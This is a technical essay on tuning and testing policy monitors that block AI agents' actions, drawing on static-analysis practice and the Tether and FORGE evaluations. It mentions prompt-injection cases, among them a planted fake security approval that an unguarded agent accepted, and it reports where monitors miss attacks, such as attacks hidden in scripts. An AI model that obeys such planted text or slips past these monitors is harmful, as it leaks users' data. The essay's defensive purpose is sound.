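The first scan of an old codebase can produce hundreds of alarms that nobody has time to read. On a pull request (a proposed change to the code), GitHub shows only the alarms that the change introduces. If the codebase has 400 old alarms and the change adds two, the developer sees only those two and can fix them easily because the code is still familiar. By default, a new security alarm of high or critical severity makes the pull request's check fail. The 400 old alarms remain on a separate list, and real flaws among them may go unfixed for years.

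An agent monitor can filter its warnings in the same way. A taint label spreads to every later message in a session, so a rule that warns about taint should report only the first tainted event. The monitor can't filter blocks this way, because it still has to stop the second email even if the agent has already leaked a document once.

A developer who dismisses a CodeQL alarm chooses one of three reasons: it is a false positive, the code is used only in tests, or the team won't fix it. A false positive is evidence against the query or a library description. An alarm in test code suggests the query should cover fewer files. "Won't fix" means somebody has accepted a real problem, so it isn't evidence against the query. A team that counted all three as query errors would weaken queries that work. The operator of an agent needs to make the same distinction when a person overrides a denial.

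### How many false alarms people tolerate

Coverity sold a static analysis tool to hundreds of companies. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), Bessey, Block, Chelf and colleagues report that false-alarm rates above 30 per cent easily led users to ignore the tool and miss real bugs among the false alarms. Users who had lost trust in the tool also dismissed complicated real bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed for a false-alarm rate below 20 per cent in its stable checks. Clear explanations also mattered because developers tended to treat alarms they didn't understand as false.

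Google set a stricter limit for Tricorder, its platform for showing analysis results during code review. In *Tricorder* (2015), Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues count an alarm as an "effective false positive" if the developer chooses not to act on it, even if the alarm is correct. Developers can click "Not useful" on any result, and the Tricorder team can switch off a check that exceeds the 10 per cent limit until its authors improve it. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), Google allows virtually no false positives from checks built into the compiler, because these stop the build.

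The compiler standard is the closer precedent for a blocking rule. Google's way of counting useless alarms doesn't work for agents, because a developer who ignores an alarm gives some evidence that it was useless, while an agent may follow a wrong denial as readily as a correct one.

A user can't tell from GitHub's labels how many false alarms to expect. In the IRIS study, presented at a conference in 2025, Li and colleagues estimated that about 90 per cent of CodeQL's alarms were false. That figure is probably too high, because the benchmark has one known vulnerability per project and the study counted reports of any other real flaw as false. It is still far above the limits on false alarms at Coverity and Google.

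### Language models as a second filter

Recent studies use language models to sort alarms before a person sees them. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to help decide whether a program can follow the reported path. The method removed 72 to 96 per cent of the false alarms and dismissed 3 of 45 real bugs.

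A second study, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), used 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, 328 false and 105 real. Developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to check an alarm, so checking the false ones would take 55 to 109 hours. Methods that combined a language model with static analysis removed 94 to 98 per cent of the false alarms, leaving about 7 to 20. According to the study, these methods kept most of the real bugs. If they dismissed real bugs at the rate found in the 2025 study, they would miss about 7 of the 105.

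*Tether* reports a related test on agents. Its developers compared Tether with Auto Mode, a language-model monitor that reviews the commands of the coding agent Claude Code. They ran Auto Mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

| Monitor | Attacks missed, of 344 | Ordinary runs stopped, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 0 | 74 |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 29 | 155 |
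| Auto Mode, with Tether's policy | 37 | 55 |

With the policy, Auto Mode stopped fewer ordinary runs than Tether did, but it missed more attacks than it did without the policy, because it applied the list of permitted addresses inconsistently. It didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts, with or without the policy. The comparison favours Tether because it covers only runs whose actions Tether can trace.

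If a language model wrongly dismisses an alarm about code, the bug remains, but someone may find it later. If the model wrongly overrules a decision to block an agent's action, the harmful action runs at once, and an attacker may have written the text that caused the mistake. An operator can safely have a model sort logged alarms for a reviewer, but should not let it cancel a denial.

### How small error rates add up

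Suppose that an agent runs under 200 blocking rules and that each rule wrongly denies 0.01 per cent of acceptable calls. If the errors are independent, an acceptable call passes all the rules with a probability of 0.9999^200, or about 98 per cent. The monitor therefore wrongly stops about 2 per cent of calls. For *r* rules with error rate *e* and a run of *c* acceptable calls, the probability of at least one false denial is

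*P* = 1 − (1 − *e*)^(*r* · *c*)

With 200 rules and 50 calls, the exponent is 10,000 and *P* is 63 per cent. Solving the equation for *e* shows how accurate each rule must be to keep *P* at 5 per cent.

| Rules | Calls per run | Runs with a false denial, at 0.01% per rule | Error rate per rule that keeps this to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 9.5% | 51 per million calls |
| 200 | 50 | 63% | 5 per million calls |
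| 200 | 500 | over 99.9% | 0.5 per million calls |

An error rate of 5 per million is hard to demonstrate. An operator would need to see a rule allow about 584,000 independent acceptable calls without a false denial to be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is that low.

Most rules, however, apply to only a few tools. If only 10 of the 200 rules apply to each call, and each wrongly denies 0.01 per cent of the calls it applies to, a run of 50 calls has a 4.9 per cent chance of a false denial. Writing narrow rules therefore reduces false denials as much as making each rule more accurate.

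Errors are rarely independent. If all 200 rules rely on the same faulty label, they may all fail on the same calls. The monitor then wrongly stops only 0.01 per cent of calls, and at most 0.5 per cent of runs have a false denial. If no two rules fail on the same call, the monitor wrongly stops exactly 2 per cent of calls, barely more than under independence.

Errors can also cluster within a run. Suppose each run makes 50 calls and the monitor wrongly denies 2 per cent of calls overall. If those errors all come from wrong taint labels that cause the monitor to deny every call in a run, only 2 per cent of runs are affected. If the errors are spread evenly, every run has one. The average is one false denial per run in both cases, so an operator should measure the share of affected runs as well as the share of denied calls.

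Palumbo and colleagues saw this kind of clustering when they had a language model translate the airline policy into Datalog five times. They tested each translation five times on each of three tasks. Of the 75 trials, 8 failed, 7 of them on the same task. The faulty translations required every customer to give an accepted reason for cancelling, or to confirm the cancellation in their latest message. The original policy requires a reason only when the customer relies on travel insurance. Under one translation, the task failed all five times. An average error rate would not show that customers with this request could never cancel under that translation.

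### Denials in FORGE's customer-service tests

The tests of FORGE on τ²-Bench show how often a hand-written policy stops an agent. Palumbo and colleagues ran each of three language models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, four times with FORGE and four times without.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with FORGE | 600 | 1,368 |
| Denied calls | 93 | 153 |
| Trials with at least one denial | 68 (11.3%) | 131 (9.6%) |
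| Successful trials among these | 52 (76.5%) | 108 (82.4%) |
| Success rate in all trials without FORGE | 74.7% | 86.3% |
| Success rate in all trials with FORGE | 81.5% | 87.4% |

Many denials point to mistakes an agent could correct. In the airline trials, 42 denied calls were attempts to cancel reservations that didn't qualify under the policy, and 22 were attempts to add bags that nobody had asked for. In the retail trials, 27 denied calls lacked the customer's confirmation.

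A task's success after a denial doesn't show that the denial was right. If the monitor wrongly requires a second confirmation, the agent can ask again, the customer can say yes, and the task can still succeed. A task can also fail after a correct denial if the agent gives up. The benchmark's score doesn't show whether a denial was right, because it depends mainly on the final state of the database and sometimes on what the agent told the customer. In the retail trials run without FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues found 17 in which the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of these still received full marks.

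False denials caused at most 2.7 per cent of all airline trials and 1.7 per cent of all retail trials to fail, since only 16 airline trials and 23 retail trials failed after a denial. Harmless false denials could have occurred in a larger share of trials. Measuring that share would require comparing each denied call with the written policy.

FORGE denied something in 33 of the 150 airline combinations of task and model. Palumbo and colleagues also report that the success rate for those 33 rose from 38.6 per cent without FORGE to 69.7 per cent with it. For the other 117, it was 84.8 per cent both with and without FORGE. Across all 150, the gain was 6.8 points.

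Selecting cases by denial also distorts the comparison. A combination enters the group because an agent attempted something forbidden in one of the four trials with FORGE, which picks out difficult tasks but also trials in which the agent happened to behave badly. Nobody selected the trials without FORGE this way, so they probably contain fewer such attempts, and this may make FORGE look less helpful than it was. The group without denials has the opposite bias, because its trials with FORGE are ones in which the agent happened to behave well. The success rates for all trials avoid both problems and show a clear gain for the airline and a small one for retail.

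Whether an agent can recover from a blocked action also depends on what is needed to get the action allowed. An airline agent can ask for a missing confirmation. On AgentDojo, the agent often can't do anything to make an argument's origin acceptable, and agents completed only about a quarter of the attack-free runs in which an action was blocked.

### False alarms in Tether

Tether's developers counted runs instead of calls. Their false-alarm rates of 2.3 and 5.0 per cent stand for 5 of 218 ordinary runs in one benchmark and 69 of 1,372 in the other. The 74 cases had three causes:

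- In 50 runs, the agent edited a protected file, such as the list of user accounts, although the task hadn't asked for it.
- In 17 runs, a broad command such as a search through all folders opened secret files, and Tether assumed that the agent had read them.
- In 7 runs, the agent contacted an outside address that the task hadn't declared.

The developers regard the denials for edits and addresses as correct under the policy, and suggest that Tether could ask the user in such cases. Only the 17 search cases, 1.1 per cent of all ordinary runs, come from imprecise tracking. The distinction between correct and imprecise denials may not matter much to someone whose package installation has failed.

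The rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the developers used a language model to refine the policy repeatedly, testing it on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many ordinary ones. New tasks would probably produce more false alarms.

When attacks are rare, nearly all blocks can be wrong even if only 5 per cent of ordinary runs are stopped. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains an attack. At the combined rate of 4.7 per cent, Tether would stop about 470 ordinary runs for every attack it blocked, so only about one block in 471 would be justified. The developers also note that real attacks are rare and that most blocked actions will be harmless. An operator therefore needs to know both how many acceptable actions each rule stops and how many of its alarms are real. CodeQL's precision label covers only the second.

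### Log, warn, ask or block

These results suggest using four levels of response. A new rule would normally start at the lowest and move up as evidence accumulates.

| Level | What happens | Evidence for moving a rule to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The action runs, and the monitor stores the alarm | The rule matches the examples its author had in mind |
| Warn | The action runs, and the user or operator gets a notice | Reviewers find no more than about 10% of logged alarms useless |
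| Ask | The action waits until a named person approves it | The person has enough information to decide, and sometimes refuses |
| Block | The action doesn't run, and the agent gets an explanation | False denials are rare enough for all blocking rules together, or the harm is too great to risk |

The 10 per cent limit comes from Tricorder, and nobody has tested it on agents. For blocking, the share of real alarms has to be weighed against the harm. Let *p* be the share of a rule's alarms that are real, *H* the harm from one bad action, *D* the cost of one false denial, *Q* the cost of asking a person, and *m* the share of bad actions that this person approves by mistake. If the person never refuses an acceptable action, the average costs per alarm are:

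- for letting the action run: *p* · *H*
- for blocking: (1 − *p*) · *D*
- for asking: *Q* + *p* · *m* · *H*

Suppose that 2 per cent of a rule's alarms are real. A bad action takes 2,000 minutes of work to repair, a false denial wastes 10 minutes, and asking a person takes one. On average, letting every action run loses 40 minutes per alarm and blocking every action loses 9.8. Asking loses 3 minutes if the person misses 5 per cent of the bad actions. If the harm were 100 times greater, asking would lose 201 minutes and blocking would still lose 9.8. A rule whose alarms are mostly false can therefore be worth enforcing if it protects against something like the loss of a customer database.

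In the running example, the rule against sending secret data under the influence of an untrusted document should block the email, because nobody can take back a sent email. A rule about external emails that depend only on an untrusted document could prompt for approval when the address is unfamiliar and only log the email when the user supplied the address. Most of Tether's alarms about protected files should also prompt for approval.

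The level can be stored as a fact, separate from the rule that detects the problem:

```
Alarm("secret-send", a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

Deny(a) :- Alarm(r, a), Level(r, "block").
Deny(a) :- Alarm(r, a), Level(r, "ask"), not Approved(r, a).
```

The monitor can support "ask" without a new kind of verdict by denying the action until it has a record of the approval, as FORGE already does when a client requests project data. Because a rule's level is a Datalog fact, an operator can lower a faulty rule from "block" to "ask" within seconds.

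A rule should move to a less strict response when reviewers find that many of its denials were wrong, when one group of users accounts for most of them, or when a tool changes and its description no longer fits. If a rule fails to match an attack, its author has to correct its conditions, because a stricter response wouldn't have helped. After a new attack, an operator may reasonably start a rule at "block" without much evidence, but should set a date on which it drops back to "ask" unless somebody renews it. Replaying past runs before release can provide some of the evidence.

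### Exceptions and habitual approvals

Dismissing a CodeQL alarm closes one report about one place in the code, whereas an exception to an agent rule permits actions nobody has seen yet. Suppose a company exempts a code-hosting site from its upload rule because its builds need the site. An attacker can open an account there and have the agent upload secrets to it. Limiting the exception to the one repository the builds need would let them run and still block uploads to the attacker's account.

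Tether's benchmark policy includes many lists of permitted addresses and exempt paths. If a task requires writing to a protected folder, the developers permit it for that task only. This is a good pattern because the exception ends with the task. Longer-lasting exceptions should name the rule, the tool and the destination, and have an owner and an expiry date. The operator should also log each use, so that it can remove exceptions nobody has used for months.

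The agent must not be able to create an exception through what it reads or writes. In FORGE's information-flow test, the planted instruction included a claim that the head of security had already approved the outside address for a compliance audit. The agent without FORGE accepted this claim. Approvals should therefore enter the event graph only through a channel that the agent cannot write to and its documents cannot influence.

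People who approve requests can also make mistakes, particularly when almost every request is harmless. If one person oversees 200 runs a day and the monitor flags 4.7 per cent of them for approval, that person gets about nine requests a day. With one attack in 10,000 runs, a harmful request arrives about every 50 days, after some 470 harmless ones. By then, the person may be approving requests out of habit. In the cost example, asking for approval costs more than blocking once the person approves more than 22 per cent of the bad actions.

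An operator can't tell from a high approval rate whether the rule is too strict or the approver has stopped reading. To find out, the operator can occasionally insert a test request that the approver should refuse, with the action disabled. The share of test requests that people approve directly estimates *m*. If it is high, the operator should ask fewer questions or let the rule block the action. Each approval request should also show the path from the untrusted document to the email, much as GitHub displays data-flow paths for some CodeQL queries.

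An approval must also apply to a particular action. In FORGE's airline policy, the customer's confirmation can come from anywhere earlier in the conversation and isn't tied to one reservation, so a "yes" to one booking can satisfy the check for another. In the retail policy, an earlier confirmation counts only if it belongs to the same order and the agent's proposal matches the arguments of the call. Approvals at the "ask" level need the same comparison, because the agent's second attempt is a new event and may have a different recipient or amount.

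## Testing and changing a large rule set

A rule can become too strict or too lax when somebody edits it, edits a rule it depends on, or upgrades the engine. GitHub manages this risk in CodeQL by testing queries on small examples and on real projects, and by announcing any change that users would notice. According to GitHub, CodeQL 2.26.0 runs 497 security queries in its default suite, and the extended suite adds 131.

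### One rule change in CodeQL

The query `java/unreleased-lock` looks for Java code that acquires a lock and may never release it, which can leave other parts of the program waiting forever. GitHub changed it to ignore lock types whose names end in "Pool". Such a type typically manages a collection of resources and locks one of them at a time, so its lock and unlock calls don't have to match in the usual way. A test for this change could contain two methods:

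```
void save(Lock l)       { l.lock(); write(); l.unlock(); }
void take(BufferPool p) { p.lock(); write(); p.unlock(); }
```

If `write` throws an exception, neither method reaches its unlock call. The new query should report the first method and ignore the second. The developer stores this expected result next to the test code. GitHub's *Testing custom queries* explains that CodeQL compares the query's actual results with the expected ones and fails the test if they differ. The old query fails because it reports both methods. The test includes the first method because without it, a broken query that never reported anything would pass.

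An intended change to a rule can alter the results of many tests at once. The command described in GitHub's *test accept* replaces the expected output of each failing test with its actual output. This saves work, but any mistakes in the actual output also become expected output, so reviewers have to read the changes to the expected output as carefully as the changes to the rule.

GitHub's *Supported CodeQL queries and libraries* requires every new query to start in an experimental directory. Before the query can leave that directory, its author has to write a help page and unit tests, run it on large real projects, fix any obvious performance problems and set its precision and severity labels. A query about overly permissive CORS settings, which control which other websites may read a site's data, began as an outside contribution, and GitHub later promoted it to the default security suite.

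### A thousand repositories at once

Unit tests cover only the cases their author thought of. To see how a query behaves on other people's code, a developer can use multi-repository variant analysis, which runs one query on up to 1,000 GitHub repositories. Variant analysis originally meant searching for more cases of a known vulnerability, which a researcher does by writing a query that describes the pattern and running it on other projects.

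GitHub's *Multi-repository variant analysis* describes how to run a CodeQL query on many repositories. GitHub already stores CodeQL databases for thousands of public repositories, so nobody has to build the projects again. The developer chooses a list of repositories in Visual Studio Code, and the CodeQL extension sends GitHub the query with the libraries it needs. GitHub then runs the query on each database in parallel jobs and returns the results as the jobs finish.

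The same method can test a rule change if the developer runs the old and new versions on the same list. The comparison has to match individual alarms, because different changes can produce the same totals. Suppose the old lock query raises 420 alarms and the new one raises 380. The change may have removed 40 alarms and added none, in which case a reviewer can check whether those 40 were false. But it may also have removed 60 and added 20. The comparison should also include running times, since a small edit can change a join order.

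For the lock query, the reviewer would look especially for real bugs among the removed alarms. For example, a class called `ConnectionPool` might have one ordinary lock for the whole pool, which the new version would ignore because of the class's name.

Both versions must also run on the same databases. GitHub keeps only the latest database for each repository's default branch, so two runs a week apart may analyse different code. Trail of Bits' *Introducing mrva, a terminal-first approach to CodeQL multi-repo variant analysis* (2025) describes an alternative that runs on the developer's own machine, which makes it easier to keep a fixed set of databases.

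### Change notes and old predicates

A developer who changes a query's results adds a short change note to the pack that contains it. For the lock query, it could look like this:

```
---
category: minorAnalysis
---
* `java/unreleased-lock` now ignores lock types named `...Pool`.
```

The category determines the pack's next version number. The table applies the rules in GitHub's *CodeQL pack change notes* to a query pack at version 1.4.5.

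| Change | Next version |
|---|---|
| Somebody deletes a query | 2.0.0 |
| Somebody adds a query or changes its precision label | 1.5.0 |
| Results change enough for users to notice | 1.5.0 |
| Results change only for relatively few users | 1.4.6 |
| A query runs faster with the same results | 1.4.6 |

An agent policy needs a different scale. A new denial can stop a task, so an operator could treat every one as a change that may break other people's work.

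GitHub promises to keep a released query or library for a year after marking it as deprecated, except where it is technically unable to mark it. This gives other teams time to move their own queries to the replacement. When GitHub deleted the predicate `getAllocatorCall` from a C++ class, it named `getDeallocatorCall` as the replacement in the change note. When it made a larger change to the data-flow library, it kept the old interface working through a wrapper that translated it into the new one. GitHub's *Release preparation for version 2.12.5* warns that results could still differ slightly if a query had several configurations in scope.

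A deprecated relation can also become empty while the rules that use it continue to run. For example, when the developers changed how CodeQL reads TypeScript, GitHub warned that the classes `Type` and `Symbol` would have no members in new databases. Queries that used them would still compile, with a warning, but could return different results. A similar change in an agent monitor could disable a policy. If a new version of the monitor recorded untrusted inputs under another name, UntrustedInput would be empty, the rules would derive no taint, and the email in the running example would go out. A test that expects a denial would fail immediately.

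### When the engine is wrong

An engine can compute the wrong fixpoint even when the rules and facts are correct. Optimisations are a likely cause, because they replace the rules an author wrote with others that should be equivalent. Nobody knows the correct output for thousands of randomly generated rule sets, so researchers check engines with metamorphic testing, which compares the results of related programs.

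The denial rule in the email example has the conditions ExternalSend, Tainted and HasSecret. Repeating a condition must not change the result, adding one must not create new denials, and dropping one must not remove any. If the engine derives Deny(v6) from this rule but not from the version without HasSecret, it has a bug, whether or not Deny(v6) is correct.

*Finding Cross-rule Optimization Bugs in Datalog Engines* (2024) compares three tools that work this way. The first, queryFuzz (2021), changes one rule at a time. It relies on programs without negation being monotonic, which means that more input can never produce less output. queryFuzz found 13 bugs that caused wrong results in three engines. DLSmith (2023) also records how the relations depend on each other, which lets it add or remove whole rules.

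The third tool, Deopt, looks for faults in optimisations that span several rules, such as magic sets. It builds a program one rule at a time and compares the engine's result with the result of a reference program, in which the engine evaluates each rule separately. Deopt found 30 bugs in Soufflé, CozoDB, µZ and DDlog, of which 13 produced wrong results and the rest caused crashes or errors. Crashes and errors are less dangerous for an agent monitor, because it can refuse an action when its engine fails but gets no warning of a wrong result.

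The counts don't measure how often an ordinary policy would trigger such a bug, because fuzzers generate unusual programs. An operator can still rerun all policy tests after each engine upgrade, and can compare verdicts from two evaluators. Soufflé's interpreter and compiler are not fully independent evaluators, because an error in producing the relational algebra program they share would affect both.

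### Checking rules without running an agent

Some errors are visible in the rules themselves. Palumbo and colleagues suggest checking for Allow and Deny rules that contradict each other, redundant rules, and the conditions under which a policy would block a sensitive action.

A rule is redundant if another rule subsumes it, meaning that the other rule already covers every case. Here are two rules about secret data:

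```
R1:  Deny(a) :- Uses(a, t), SendsOut(t), HasSecret(a).
R2:  Deny(b) :- Uses(b, "send_email"), SendsOut("send_email"),
                HasSecret(b), Tainted(b).
```

A program can test whether R1 subsumes R2 in three steps:

1. Replace the variable b in R2 with a new constant, x.
2. Treat R2's conditions as facts: Uses(x, "send_email"), SendsOut("send_email"), HasSecret(x) and Tainted(x).
3. Run R1 on these facts.

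With a = x and t = "send_email", R1 derives Deny(x), which is also R2's conclusion. R1 therefore denies every action that R2 denies, so deleting R2 would change no verdict. For the reverse test, R1's conditions become the facts Uses(x, y), SendsOut(y) and HasSecret(x). R2 doesn't match them because y is not "send_email" and there is no Tainted fact, so R1 is not redundant.

Redundancy can reveal a mistake. If the author wrote R2 to narrow R1 to tainted emails but forgot to delete R1, the monitor still denies every external send with secret data, so the new condition has no effect.

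The check for contradictions looks for an action that could match both an Allow and a Deny rule. Suppose one rule allows emails to the user's manager and another denies emails with secret data. An email to the manager with secret data matches both. FORGE would block it because Deny takes precedence, but whoever wrote the rules may have intended an exception for managers.

A third check looks for rules that can never fire. Some are easy to find, such as a rule about `send_mail` when the tool is called `send_email`. Others can be found only if the checker is given constraints on the facts. For example, if every action uses exactly one tool, a rule with the conditions Uses(a, "read_file") and Uses(a, "send_email") can never fire.

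Recursion makes these checks harder. The following relation marks tainted events by following dependencies two steps at a time:

```
Reached(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Reached(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), UntrustedInput(f).
Reached(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), DependsOn(f, g), Reached(g).
```

The first rule covers chains of length zero, the second covers length one, and the third adds two steps. Together they cover every length, so Reached always contains the same events as Tainted. A denial rule that uses Reached is therefore redundant if another uses Tainted in the same place. The three-step test does not detect this, because it has the fact Reached(x) but not Tainted(x). A person can prove that these two relations are equal, but no algorithm can decide equality for every pair of recursive definitions.

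Negation extends the difficulty to the other checks. A rule with the conditions Reached(a) and `not Tainted(a)` can never fire, but proving this again requires comparing two recursive relations. For plain Datalog, without assumptions about which facts can occur together, the limits are:

| Check | No recursion or "not" | Recursion without "not" | Recursion and "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a rule redundant? | complete | incomplete | incomplete |
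| Can Allow and Deny both match an action? | complete | complete | incomplete |
| Can a rule ever fire? | complete | complete | incomplete |

An incomplete check can still be useful if its findings are correct. The three-step test never flags a necessary rule as redundant, but it may miss a redundant one. Outside functions are another source of incompleteness, because a checker can't determine that two string tests exclude each other unless somebody describes what the tests do.

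### Rules written by language models

Language models can write rules faster than people can review them. The first difficulty is getting the rules to compile, because QL, the language of CodeQL queries, is rare in training data. *QLPro* (2025) divides the work among three roles. A writer drafts a CodeQL query, an executor compiles and runs it, and a repairer reads the error messages and suggests corrections to the writer. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) describes KNighter, which uses a code change that fixed a vulnerability to write checkers for Clang, a C and C++ compiler. KNighter also checks and repairs syntax in a loop.

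A rule that compiles may still search for the wrong thing. In *LLMxCPG* (2025), a model writes queries for Joern, another tool that searches a database built from code. One model, asked for all calls named `print`, wrote a query that searched the text of the whole call instead of its name. Experts also found that the queries matched the intended vulnerability in 76 per cent of the cases that the system then classified correctly. Among the misclassified cases, 40 per cent of the queries targeted a different type of weakness.

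*QLCoder* uses a stricter test. A query succeeds only if it reports the known vulnerability in the old version of a program but not in the patched version. The two versions differ in little besides the flaw, so a query that reports every similar piece of code fails. QLCoder passed in 53.4 per cent of cases. Claude Code, the coding agent it builds on, passed in about 10 per cent on its own.

An agent policy usually starts from written text instead of a known vulnerability. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check a translated policy for coverage (at least one rule represents each requirement in the text) and faithfulness (the text justifies each rule). Numbered requirements make coverage easy to check, but a rule with the right number can still be wrong. To test faithfulness, the pipeline gives a language model only the Datalog rule and its number, has it describe in plain words what the rule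 does, and compares that description with the original requirement. The model doesn't see the original text, so it can't simply repeat the requirement.

The pipeline also ran the airline agent without enforcement and asked a language model to judge each recorded action against the written policy. It then revised the Datalog rules until they agreed with every judgment except those the pipeline identified as errors. All the translations reached this agreement, yet some later blocked legitimate cancellations. The recordings behind the faulty rules contained three cancellation attempts, all of which the judge had marked as violations, so a rule that denied every cancellation would have agreed with the judge.

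The judge and the translator also used the same model, so they could both misread a sentence in the same way. For both reasons, the tests need examples of permitted actions, and a person has to decide at least some of the expected verdicts.

### Test traces for an agent policy

The counterpart of CodeQL's test code is a collection of traces with an expected verdict for each candidate action. Traces that differ in one condition are especially useful, like QLCoder's old and patched programs. For the email rule, four are enough:

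| Trace | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| Untrusted document, sensitive file, outside address | deny |
| Untrusted document, public price list, outside address | allow |
| Untrusted document, sensitive file, internal address | allow |
| Trusted document, sensitive file, outside address | allow |

Each of the last three traces fails exactly one of the rule's three conditions. If somebody accidentally deletes the HasSecret condition, the monitor blocks the price list and the second test fails. A rule with *n* conditions needs *n* + 1 such traces, so 200 four-condition rules need up to 1,000. Some traces can test several rules, and a program can generate many of the traces by changing one fact at a time.

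The operator should test with recorded traces as well as artificial ones, because recorded traces contain tool results and user requests that no author would have invented. The operator replays the recorded traces under the old and new rules and lists every action whose verdict changes. A reviewer then decides whether each change is right, as with the alarms from the lock query.

### What replay can't show

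A replayed trace is reliable only up to the first changed verdict. For example, once unscanned edits total more than 1,000 lines, FORGE's policy for a coding agent denies further edits until a security scan passes. Suppose the operator wants to lower the limit to 500 lines and replays a trace with six edits of 200 lines each, followed by a successful scan.

| Edit | Unscanned lines before it, as recorded | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 500 |
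|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | allow | allow |
| 2 | 200 | allow | allow |
| 3 | 400 | allow | allow |
| 4 | 600 | allow | deny |
| 5 | 800 | allow | deny |
| 6 | 1,000 | allow | deny |

The replay counts three new denials, but the recorded trace doesn't show how a live agent would have responded to a denial. The agent would have received an explanation at the fourth edit and could have run the scan at once. If the scan had passed, the count would have returned to zero and the remaining three edits would have gone through, leaving one denial in the session. If the scan had found a flaw, the agent would have rewritten some code, and the later edits would have been different. The agent might also have given up.

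The problem also occurs when the operator relaxes a rule. If the old monitor denied an email and the new one allows it, the rest of the trace shows the agent reacting to a denial that would no longer happen. The agent may also act differently after the same verdict if the explanation is reworded.

If replaying a trace under the new rules changes no verdict or explanation, the rules would not have interfered with the recorded run, and the whole trace remains valid. If this is true of 960 out of 1,000 traces, reviewers only have to judge the first change in each of the other 40. The operator can then rerun those tasks in a test environment. Each task needs several runs because a language model may act differently from one run to the next.

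After these tests, the rule can run on live traffic at the "log" level, without blocking. This trial adds recent tasks that the stored traces lack but, as in replay, the session continues unchanged after the first action that the rule would have denied. The operator should therefore count affected sessions, not individual alarms. To find out how agents recover from a denial, the operator has to turn blocking on, perhaps for a small share of sessions first.

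### Why task success is a poor test

A simpler test is to compare how many tasks the agent completes on a benchmark before and after a rule change. This shows whether a policy interferes with the agent's work, but it can miss a broken security rule.

In 17 of the τ²-Bench retail trials without FORGE, for example, the agent looked up products before the identity check, and 13 of those trials received full reward. Palumbo and colleagues also found three trials in which the agent modified an order's items and then changed its address in a later turn, which the policy forbids. All three received full reward because the database ended up the same as if the agent had made the changes in the permitted order.

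If a developer accidentally deleted the rule that requires authentication, and agents then behaved as they did in those trials, the success rate would fall by only 0.3 percentage points (4 of 1,368 retail trials), even if early product access caused the other four of the 17 trials to fail. Nobody could distinguish that drop from ordinary variation between runs, but a test trace that expects a denial for early access would fail the first time it ran after the deletion.

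Both written policies also require the agent to make only one tool call at a time. The benchmark doesn't score this rule explicitly, and the Datalog policies don't enforce it. In the airline trials, about 34 per cent of the turns with tool calls contained more than one call, both with and without FORGE. Comparing the monitor's verdicts with the benchmark's scores wouldn't reveal the omission, because the rule is missing from both. A coverage check against the numbered requirements would.
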